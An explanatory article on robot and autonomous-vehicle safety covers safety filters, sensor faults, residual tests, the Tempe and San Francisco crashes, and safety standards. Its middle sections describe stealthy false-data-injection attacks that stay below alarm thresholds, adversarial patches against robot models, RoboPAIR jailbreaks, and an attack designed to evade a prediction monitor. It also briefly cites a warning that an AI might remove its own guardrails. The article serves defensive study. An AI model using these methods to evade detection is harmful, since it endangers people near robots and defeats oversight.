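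The formal guarantee of this filter is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, if new runs resemble the calibration runs. With the settings used on the real arm, the error may exceed the radius in up to 56 percent of the steps in a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, and this bound holds with a probability of only 75 percent. The guarantee also covers only errors in the latent state, not physical failures such as dropped tomatoes. And because the filter learns from residuals, it becomes more cautious only after something deviates from the prediction. If the belt changes speed just before the fingers close, there may be no residual yet.

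### Hazards that distance and speed don't describe

A filter that checks only positions and speeds would let a robot carry a cup of scalding coffee over a child, as long as the cup touched nothing. It would also let the robot hand someone the wrong medicine if it moved slowly and gently. In both cases h stays positive, because it doesn't include the coffee's temperature or which medicine the person needs.

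For the coffee, the missing quantity is temperature, which a sensor can measure. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. When the filter used only an ordinary camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. A third version of the filter was trained to predict infrared images but had only the ordinary camera when it ran. The robot again lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at widely varying temperatures, because the filter had learned how to respond to heat but could not measure it.

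Medication errors are harder to check for. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a latent filter that lets a user show an image of the outcome to avoid, so the robot doesn't need retraining for every new rule. An image can show a spill or a toppled vase, but a glass of water and two tablets look the same even if they are for the wrong patient or the patient has already taken today's dose. To catch these errors, the robot would have to compare the label with a prescription and a record of past doses, and neither is part of the scene that a world model predicts.

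## What if the sensors are wrong or have been deceived?

Runtime verifiers compare predictions with measurements, and safety filters calculate braking distances from measured positions, so both can fail when a sensor is wrong. If the model predicts a cup at 10 centimetres along the belt and the camera measures it at 12, the residual of 2 centimetres doesn't show which is wrong. The belt may have sped up, or someone may have knocked the camera. A robot that relies on the camera will catch the cup if the belt sped up, but miss it if the camera was knocked.

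### Faults that look like a change in the world

Many ordinary sensor faults can pass for a failed prediction. A different kind of sensor can often settle the matter.

| Fault | What the robot measures | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper blocks the camera's view | No cup, although the fingers hold it | The gap between the fingers |
| Glare from a lamp | A cup where the reflection is | A touch or force sensor |
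| The camera has turned by 1 degree | A cup 1 metre away appears 1.7 cm from its true place | A light barrier across the belt |
| The image carries a time 50 milliseconds too late | The cup appears 1 cm behind its true place | A light barrier with its own clock |
| A joint encoder has slipped by 10 degrees | A correct joint angle, although a hand 30 cm from the joint is 5 cm off | A camera on the wrist |

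A second sensor helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Glare may affect two side-by-side cameras at once, but it doesn't affect a force sensor. However, a force sensor can only show whether the robot's fingers are holding the cup, not where the cup is if they missed it.

A world model can also help to locate a fault. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTUS, a program that estimates how a robot's commands are being distorted. It gives an unchanged world model rotated or rescaled versions of the commands and finds the version whose predictions best match the camera images. On a real SO-101 arm, the researchers shifted the base joint by 10 degrees without changing the joint readings. ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera's images. Correcting the commands by this amount cut the median error in reaching a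 target from 36–38 millimetres to 3–5.5 millimetres, about the same as when the arm repeated a normal movement.

Residual size was a poor indicator of such faults because the residual also includes the model's own errors. It can shrink when a weak motor moves the arm less than commanded, since the model predicts small movements more accurately. For the weakest simulated faults, residual size had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60, close to chance. ACTUS uses only the part of the residual that a distorted command could cause. In a simulated block-pushing task, faults lowered success from 87 to 65 percent, and ACTUS restored it to 86. Five methods that adapted the world model during the task gained at most 2.3 percentage points, and four of them lowered success, perhaps because the model learned the fault as if it were part of the world. In these tests, ACTUS pooled data from 50 attempts with the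 same fault. It also assumes that the camera is right, so it can't resolve cases where the camera may be wrong.

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that repairs corrupted sensor readings before they reach a walking policy, using a simple model of how the policy normally responds to its sensors. A simulated four-legged robot with sensor faults succeeded in 259 of 640 attempts without repair and 382 with it. The monitor never intervened in 64 attempts without faults, but that is too few to rule out a false intervention rate of about 5 percent.

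### The chi-squared test

To decide whether a residual is suspiciously large, engineers compare it with its expected variance. If the errors of the prediction and the measurement are independent, this is the sum of their variances. With the values from the Kalman update, 4 square centimetres for the prediction and 1 for the photograph, the sum S is 5. The test then computes

z = r²/S,

where r is the residual. For several measurements at once, r is a list of numbers, S is a matrix, and z = rᵀS⁻¹r. If the errors are Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. For a single measurement, 95 percent of values lie below 3.84, so a 95 percent test raises an alarm when

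|r| > √(3.84 × 5) ≈ 4.4 centimetres.

The residual of 2 centimetres gives z = 0.8 and no alarm.

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) explains that, under these assumptions, the threshold exactly determines the expected false-alarm rate. Lowering that rate from 5 to 0.1 percent per photograph raises the limit from 4.4 to 7.4 centimetres, so the test misses more real faults.

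### Errors that stay below the alarm

Suppose the camera's readings suddenly put the cup 3 centimetres too far along the belt. Uncertainty about the belt raises the prediction's variance back to 4 before every photograph, so the gain stays at 0.8. Without random noise, the estimate changes as follows.

| Photograph | Residual | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 2 | 0.6 cm | 2.9 cm |
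| 3 | 0.1 cm | 3.0 cm |

No residual reaches 4.4 centimetres. With noise included, the first photograph has a 27 percent chance of triggering an alarm, and the second has a 6 percent chance, close to the usual 5. Each new prediction starts from the biased estimate, so it matches the biased camera's measurements. The residual disappears even though the gripper is aimed 3 centimetres away from the cup, three times the gripper's clearance.

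An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately, in what control engineers call false data injection. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that false meter readings can pass the usual checks if they are consistent with one another. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analysed an attacker who controls some sensors in a system with a Kalman filter and a failure detector. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) works out the most damaging constant bias an attacker can introduce without detection.

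The attacker can avoid even the large first residual by increasing the bias gradually. If the bias grows by 0.5 centimetres per photograph, the average residual settles at about 0.6 centimetres, and the chance of an alarm on each photograph rises only from 5 to 6 percent. After 20 photographs, the estimate is almost 10 centimetres off. A test that accumulates evidence over time is more sensitive to small, persistent residuals, but the average residual would take about 50 photographs to stand out from the noise, and by then the estimate would be about 25 centimetres off. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calculates how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm, both for the chi-squared test and for a cumulative test.

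*Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an attack that reverses the sign of every residual. If the prediction is 10 centimetres and the cup is at 12, the false measurement is 8. The test squares the residual, so z is 0.8 either way, but the estimate becomes 8.4 instead of 11.6. The attacker has to know the filter's predictions and be able to replace the sensor's data.

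### Images, objects and instructions that mislead a robot

Neural networks are open to another kind of attack, because a small, carefully chosen change to an image can greatly change the network's output. Such attacks have worked on physical robots controlled by VLAs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed pattern placed in view of the camera lowered a real arm's success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed pattern made a Franka arm move to a position the attacker had chosen and stay there until the pattern was removed, when the arm resumed its task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that patterns made without access to the robot's model caused every tested attempt to fail, but it gives only qualitative results. It also notes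 that smooth arm motion and mechanical tolerance can partly compensate for wrong decisions on a real robot.

An attacker can also manipulate a robot through the instructions it receives. *Physical AI* describes RoboPAIR, a method that finds instructions that make robots controlled by language models carry out harmful actions. In tests on a driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial four-legged robot, its success rate often reached 100 percent. The sensors work correctly during such an attack, so comparing predictions with camera images wouldn't reveal it.

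WAMs have also proved vulnerable, mostly in simulation. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to every camera image, changing each pixel by at most 1.6 percent of the brightness range. For each of eight WAMs, one fixed pattern worked on all the tasks in a group. Success rates fell from 87–100 percent to 0–11 percent, and the arms moved in a direction the researchers had chosen. Random noise of the same strength left success rates at 52 percent or higher.

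*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced about 6.5 percent of the image with a patch. FastWAM's success rate on LIBERO fell from 98 to 0 percent, whereas a random patch of the same size reduced it only to 81 percent. Making the patch required only a public image encoder that several WAMs share, so it also worked on other models. But when the researchers moved the patch to another corner of the image without adapting it, success stayed above 93 percent. The paper also reports tests on a real SO-101 arm, where success fell from 92 to 0 percent with one WAM and from 80 to 20 percent with another, but its ethics statement says that all the experiments took place in simulation.

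In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a patch that also reduced FastWAM's success to 0 percent in simulation. On a real Piper arm, FastWAM with the patch failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks it could otherwise do. The researchers inserted the patch digitally into the head camera's images, so this test doesn't show whether a printed patch would work.

In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) used only the model's outputs to compute a new change for each image. These changes lowered one WAM's success rate on LIBERO from 96.5 to 43.1 percent, but on RoboTwin success fell only from 92.1 to 84.4 percent. Each change took about 3 to 30 seconds to compute, depending on the settings, which is too long for an attack on a moving robot. Li and colleagues did not test the attack on a physical robot because they could not limit the possible damage in advance.

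*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that studies report whether an attack is physically feasible, whether it transfers between robots, whether it persists through long tasks, and how much delay a defence adds. There is at least evidence that attacks on VLAs are physically feasible, whereas the physical evidence for WAMs consists mainly of Wu and colleagues' digitally altered images and the disputed SO-101 results.

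### Does predicting the future expose an attack?

Li and colleagues found that an attack can change a WAM's actions while leaving the predicted video comparatively normal. Dai and colleagues traced how this happens in five of the WAMs they tested, where the part that computes actions uses the generated future. When they replaced the attacked future with one generated from a clean image, 61 to 94 percent of the attack's effect on the action disappeared. The attack can therefore also reach the action through the prediction. Leaving out the prediction doesn't protect the robot, though, because FastWAM generates no future frames at run time and also fell to 0 percent.

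Dai and colleagues tested whether the predicted video could reveal the attack by running FastWAM's joint variant from 200 simulated starting positions. They compared the ordinary attack with one designed to keep the predicted future close to normal.

| Result | Ordinary attack | Attack that preserves the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the hand from its normal end point | 27.4 cm | 13.3 cm |
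| Share of the real visual change that appears in the prediction | 61% | 14% |

Keeping the predicted video normal halved the displacement, but the robot still failed almost every task. A monitor that checked only the predicted video could easily miss this attack. Comparing the prediction with the next camera image might reveal that the hand was in the wrong place, but only after it had moved, and only if the pattern didn't also mislead the encoder used for the comparison. Dai and colleagues did not test this comparison.

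Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, found that corrupted predictions can be easy to detect. Their detector adds a little noise to a predicted future and measures how strongly the model would change it again. For medium and strong attacks on LingBot-VA, it separated corrupted from normal futures perfectly. When they let the attacker take the detector into account, the attacker at one setting kept 56 percent of the original corruption while the detector's AUROC fell to 0.31, meaning it tended to rate corrupted futures as more normal than clean ones. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the defence holds because the attacker can avoid detection only by giving up the corruption.

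The corrupted predictions hardly affected LingBot-VA's success rate, which fell from 97.8 to 96.6 percent. The model regularly receives new camera images that can correct its course. Chen and colleagues argue that a planner that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes is more vulnerable. With another model, an attack reduced a planner's successes on one simulated task from 11 to 1 in 20 attempts, while random noise of the same strength did no harm. But in a follow-up test with a stronger attack, the planner still succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts when only the step that scored the candidate actions received the altered image. The damage came through the image used to compute the actions, so the experiment doesn't show that trusting predicted outcomes caused the failure.

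Results for LingBot-VA also show that a model's resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. On LIBERO's long tasks, it succeeded in 97 percent of attempts when Chen and colleagues corrupted its predictions and in 87 percent with Wu and colleagues' patch, but in only 4 percent with Dai and colleagues' pattern.

In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) made the videos generated by several world models collapse with nearly invisible changes to the starting image. They did not connect these models to a robot, so the effect on control is unknown.

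### What defences achieve and cost

If three independent sensors measure the cup's position, the robot can use the median. With readings of 9.9, 10.1 and 12 centimetres, the median is 10.1, and it would stay there if the third sensor reported 50. This method requires extra hardware and loses some accuracy, because when the three sensors are equally good, the variance of their median is about 35 percent higher than that of their average.

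Giving more cameras to the same network is a weaker form of redundancy, because no component compares their images. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an object designed to mislead VLAs lowered success by 14 to 19 percent when one camera could see it and by 31 to 40 percent when three could. The unaffected cameras limited the damage but did not prevent it. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the Piper arm, the robot failed every time even though the wrist camera's images were unaltered.

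Authentication lets a robot verify that data came from the right sensor and were not changed on the way. It would block attacks that replace images between the camera and the computer, but a genuine camera image of a printed pattern would pass. An attacker could also resend old genuine images. *Physical AI* therefore recommends trusted timestamps, checks that data are fresh, and action leases, which are permissions to move that soon expire. In *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016), the sensors encode their outputs so that injected data produce a detectable residual. The studies of attacks on WAMs did not test how well any of these defenses work.

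A robot can also limit how far one measurement can move its estimate. If the program treats any residual above 3 centimetres as 3, a single photograph can shift the cup's estimated position by at most 2.4 centimetres. But if the cup is actually 12 centimetres from its predicted position, the robot needs five photographs instead of two to bring its estimate within a centimetre of the cup. A slowly growing sensor bias would still distort the estimate, because each residual would stay below the limit.

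Wu and colleagues built a similar limit into FastWAM. Their defence weakens the influence of any image region that affects the actions much more than regions do in normal runs. Applying it to five of the network's 30 layers raised average success under three patches from 1.3 to 87.5 percent and left success on clean images at 93.5 percent. Applying it to all 30 layers lowered success on clean images to 53 percent. The patches were not designed to overcome the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

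When sensors disagree, the robot can slow down until it has more evidence. Suppose one sensor measures 50 centimetres of free space in front of the arm and another measures 20. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping rule allows 1.23 metres per second for the longer distance and 0.72 for the shorter. The lower speed is safe if at least one sensor doesn't overestimate the distance. But a single sensor that underestimates it can slow or stop the robot, and an attacker can exploit this. When Chen and colleagues attacked a safety check that rejected suspicious predictions, the check blocked so many attempts that the success rate fell by 18 to 39 percentage points.

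## What do accidents and safety rules say about acting before checking?

Self-driving cars also have to act on predictions before a sensor can confirm them, and investigators have reconstructed two of their accidents to within fractions of a second. The published findings don't indicate that either car used a present-day generative model. But in both accidents, the software acted on a wrong inference about a pedestrian while the car's sensors were recording data that could have corrected the error.

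### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

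The software predicted an object's path from its class and its past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, it predicted the path without using any earlier positions.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
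| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Beside the car and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Her successive positions would have revealed the crossing, since each was further across than predicted. A filter that kept its history would have consistently produced residuals in the same direction, but Uber's software started again each time it reclassified her.

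The lost time left the car too little room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking force could build up only gradually, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. When the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

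The software then held back the brakes for another second, to verify the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the pause, the software could no longer prevent the collision, and it was designed not to brake fully only to reduce the force of a collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also found that Uber's safety culture was inadequate.

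The car had a second safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be too favourable. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable.

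### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their findings into a single timeline.

The taxi had tracked both the woman and the other car. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, it had predicted paths on which the two could collide, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the software sent the braking command half a second later.

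The taxi hit her at 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

The software had classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi's body blocked much of the laser sensors' view of the area, but a side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact and could see on video that the taxi had hit someone, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

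The taxi finally stopped because its software detected a slipping wheel. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, the left front wheel was spinning at roughly 32 kilometres per hour, far faster than the car was moving, because the woman's body was holding the car back. The software reacted two seconds later, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. This check worked without recognising a person, but it was slow and could detect a problem only after the harmful movement had begun.

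Cruise recalled 950 vehicles over software that, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. Pulling over was meant to achieve what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. Pulling over can be unsafe, however, if the software is wrong about the state the car is starting from. Simplex, the arrangement in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one, has the same weakness.

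### Which action should wait for evidence?

In Tempe the software waited too long for confirmation before braking, and in San Francisco it didn't wait before driving off. Let p be the probability that a person is in the way, M the harm of hitting that person, and F the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

p > F/(F + M).

If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of hitting someone exceeds 0.01 percent. By the same threshold, a car should brake on slight evidence of a person, and after a collision it should stay stopped until it has very strong evidence that nobody is underneath.

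Needless stops can also cause problems. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these to false alarms. Cruise had already clashed with the city of San Francisco because its cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews, which is a reason to move a stopped car out of the way.

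Accounts of accidents with newer robots can be much less informative. Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots* describes a petition in Chicago to pause testing of food-delivery robots on pavements. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed, and over a quarter of them had also submitted incident reports, some involving collisions and injuries. These reports are the signers' own accounts and can't establish what a robot's software had predicted or which sensor could have corrected it.

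### How reliable does a safeguard have to be?

Factories handle the problem by assuming that the robot's task program may be wrong. A separate safety function, such as stopping the arm when a laser scanner detects someone too close, has to work whatever the task program commands. ISO 13849, an international standard for machine control systems, grades these functions by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning that they would not work when needed.

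| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, less than | At most one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 0.000003 | 330,000 hours |
| d | 0.000001 | 1 million hours |
| e | 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, used to require level d for most functions and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. The 2025 edition gives more detailed requirements for individual safety functions. It also includes the rules for robots that share a space with people, which limit the arm's speed near a person or the force of contact.

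A million hours is 114 years of continuous operation. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a function meets level d, an engineer would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is equivalent to running 1,000 robots day and night for four months. The real-robot trials of real-time chunking, which were large for this field, took 28 hours. Engineers therefore calculate the level from the known failure rates of components, the number of redundant channels and the faults that self-tests can detect. They must also follow strict software development rules. If the safety function shares a processor and code with the task program, these rules can apply to all of the software, so keeping the two separate avoids a lot of work.

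A neural network doesn't fit this method because its errors depend on its input, and no table lists how often unfamiliar scenes occur. Suppose a person reaches into a robot's path once every 100 hours and a learned checker detects 95 percent of such events. It misses one every 2,000 hours, a rate 500 times the limit for level d. This comparison is rough because the limits mainly concern hardware faults, which leaves a gap in the method. A performance level can establish that a brake will respond to a command, but not that the software will issue the command when it is needed. The Cruise accident illustrates this gap. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The components worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for the situation.

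### Learned safety functions and humanoid robots

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows a learned component to perform a safety function, but under stricter conditions. For most machines, manufacturers may assess conformity themselves, but an independent body must take part if a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its defined task and space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at any time.

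The wording leaves room for dispute about whether it covers a network that stops learning before sale. The stricter assessment also applies only to learned parts that ensure safety. If a WAM chooses the movements and a conventional scanner and brake protect people, the WAM might not need that assessment, but the manufacturer still has to account for the movements the WAM could produce.

This division of labour is harder to achieve in a humanoid. An ordinary emergency stop ends by cutting power to the motors, which leaves a fixed arm standing but makes a balancing robot fall. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres. To stop safely, the robot has to keep balancing or lower itself to the ground before the motors lose power, so the software that balances it becomes part of the safety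 function.

Since 2025, ISO has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to combine existing standards with their own risk assessments. Meanwhile, humanoid shipments are projected to grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026).

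### Why a success rate is not a safety rate

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November 2026. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), an Apptronik humanoid used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them in the order the line needed them, with 96 percent success. DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the trials.

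A 96 percent success rate means one failure in 25 attempts on average. Leaving a bracket in its container and dropping one on somebody's foot each count as one failure. An attempt can also be dangerous and still count as a success, if the arm swings past a worker's face before delivering the bracket.

A robot that fails less often may still injure people just as often if each failure is more dangerous. Suppose a robot makes 60 picks an hour and succeeds 96 percent of the time, so 2.4 picks an hour fail. If one failed pick in 10,000 injures someone, an injury occurs about every 4,200 hours, or roughly every two years of single-shift work. A better model might succeed 99 percent of the time, with 0.6 failures an hour. But if one in 2,500 of those failures causes an injury, perhaps because the arm moves faster, the injury rate stays the same. DeepMind reports that its new model completes tasks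 20 to 30 percent faster than the previous baseline. If a 25 percent gain came entirely from faster arm movement, a collision would involve 56 percent more energy.

The share of failures that cause harm is also hard to measure in a short trial. Even if a robot made 1,000 picks without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could be as high as one in 330. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements, and that such mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

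A safety test therefore has to record how failures end, how close people were, how hard any contact was, and how many hours the test covered. The simulated test of the UNISafe filter did part of this by counting failures separately from attempts the robot left unfinished.

### Separate safeguards or better judgement?

Some researchers want protection that works even when the learned model is wrong. The Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue* argues that a robot shouldn't use a chatbot's reasoning to decide whether it may swing a heavy arm near someone's face. It calls for safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as protected zones around people. The Tempe crash supports this position, since the Volvo system that Uber had disabled didn't depend on Uber's classifications.

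Others expect robots to rely more on learned judgement for safety, because many hazards depend on context. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the robotics researcher Alexander Robey says developers have to go far beyond current alignment efforts. One illustration shows a robot that must judge from its surroundings whether it can safely cross a street. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson similarly argue that physical AI needs new alignment techniques, interpretability tools and tests. They also warn that a system with access to its own hardware might remove its guardrails, which is a reason to put some safeguards out of its reach.

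In tests, learned judgement is improving but is still far less reliable than factories require of a safety function. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model identifies key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, an error of that size changes the amount poured by 48 millilitres. 凤凰网 reports that another model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5 percent of the disguised harmful instructions in a new robot benchmark, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Even at the higher rate, one in 200 such instructions gets through, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

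Google DeepMind's policy combines both approaches. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The model is supposed to stop work when a person enters its area, but Google DeepMind says this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes customers responsible for using the robot safely.

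Regulators could settle part of the question by deciding what developers must prove. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* finds that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't cover all the risks. It recommends mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability. The Oxford Martin School article warns that until regulators assign liability, market pressure will favour fast deployment over careful engineering.

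The two positions are easier to reconcile if a learned model may tighten the limits on a robot but never loosen them. A certified controller could cap the arm's speed near people, while a learned model detects that a cup holds scalding coffee and slows the arm further. If the model fails to detect the coffee, the cap still applies, though it may not prevent a burn. If the model slows the arm for a cup of cold water, the robot loses a little time. This arrangement fails when the safe response takes skill, as when a humanoid has to regain its balance or an arm has to turn a pouring jug upright. A certified controller that can only slow or stop the motors can't do either, so the robot needs a more complex controller, and someone has to show that it will work when needed.
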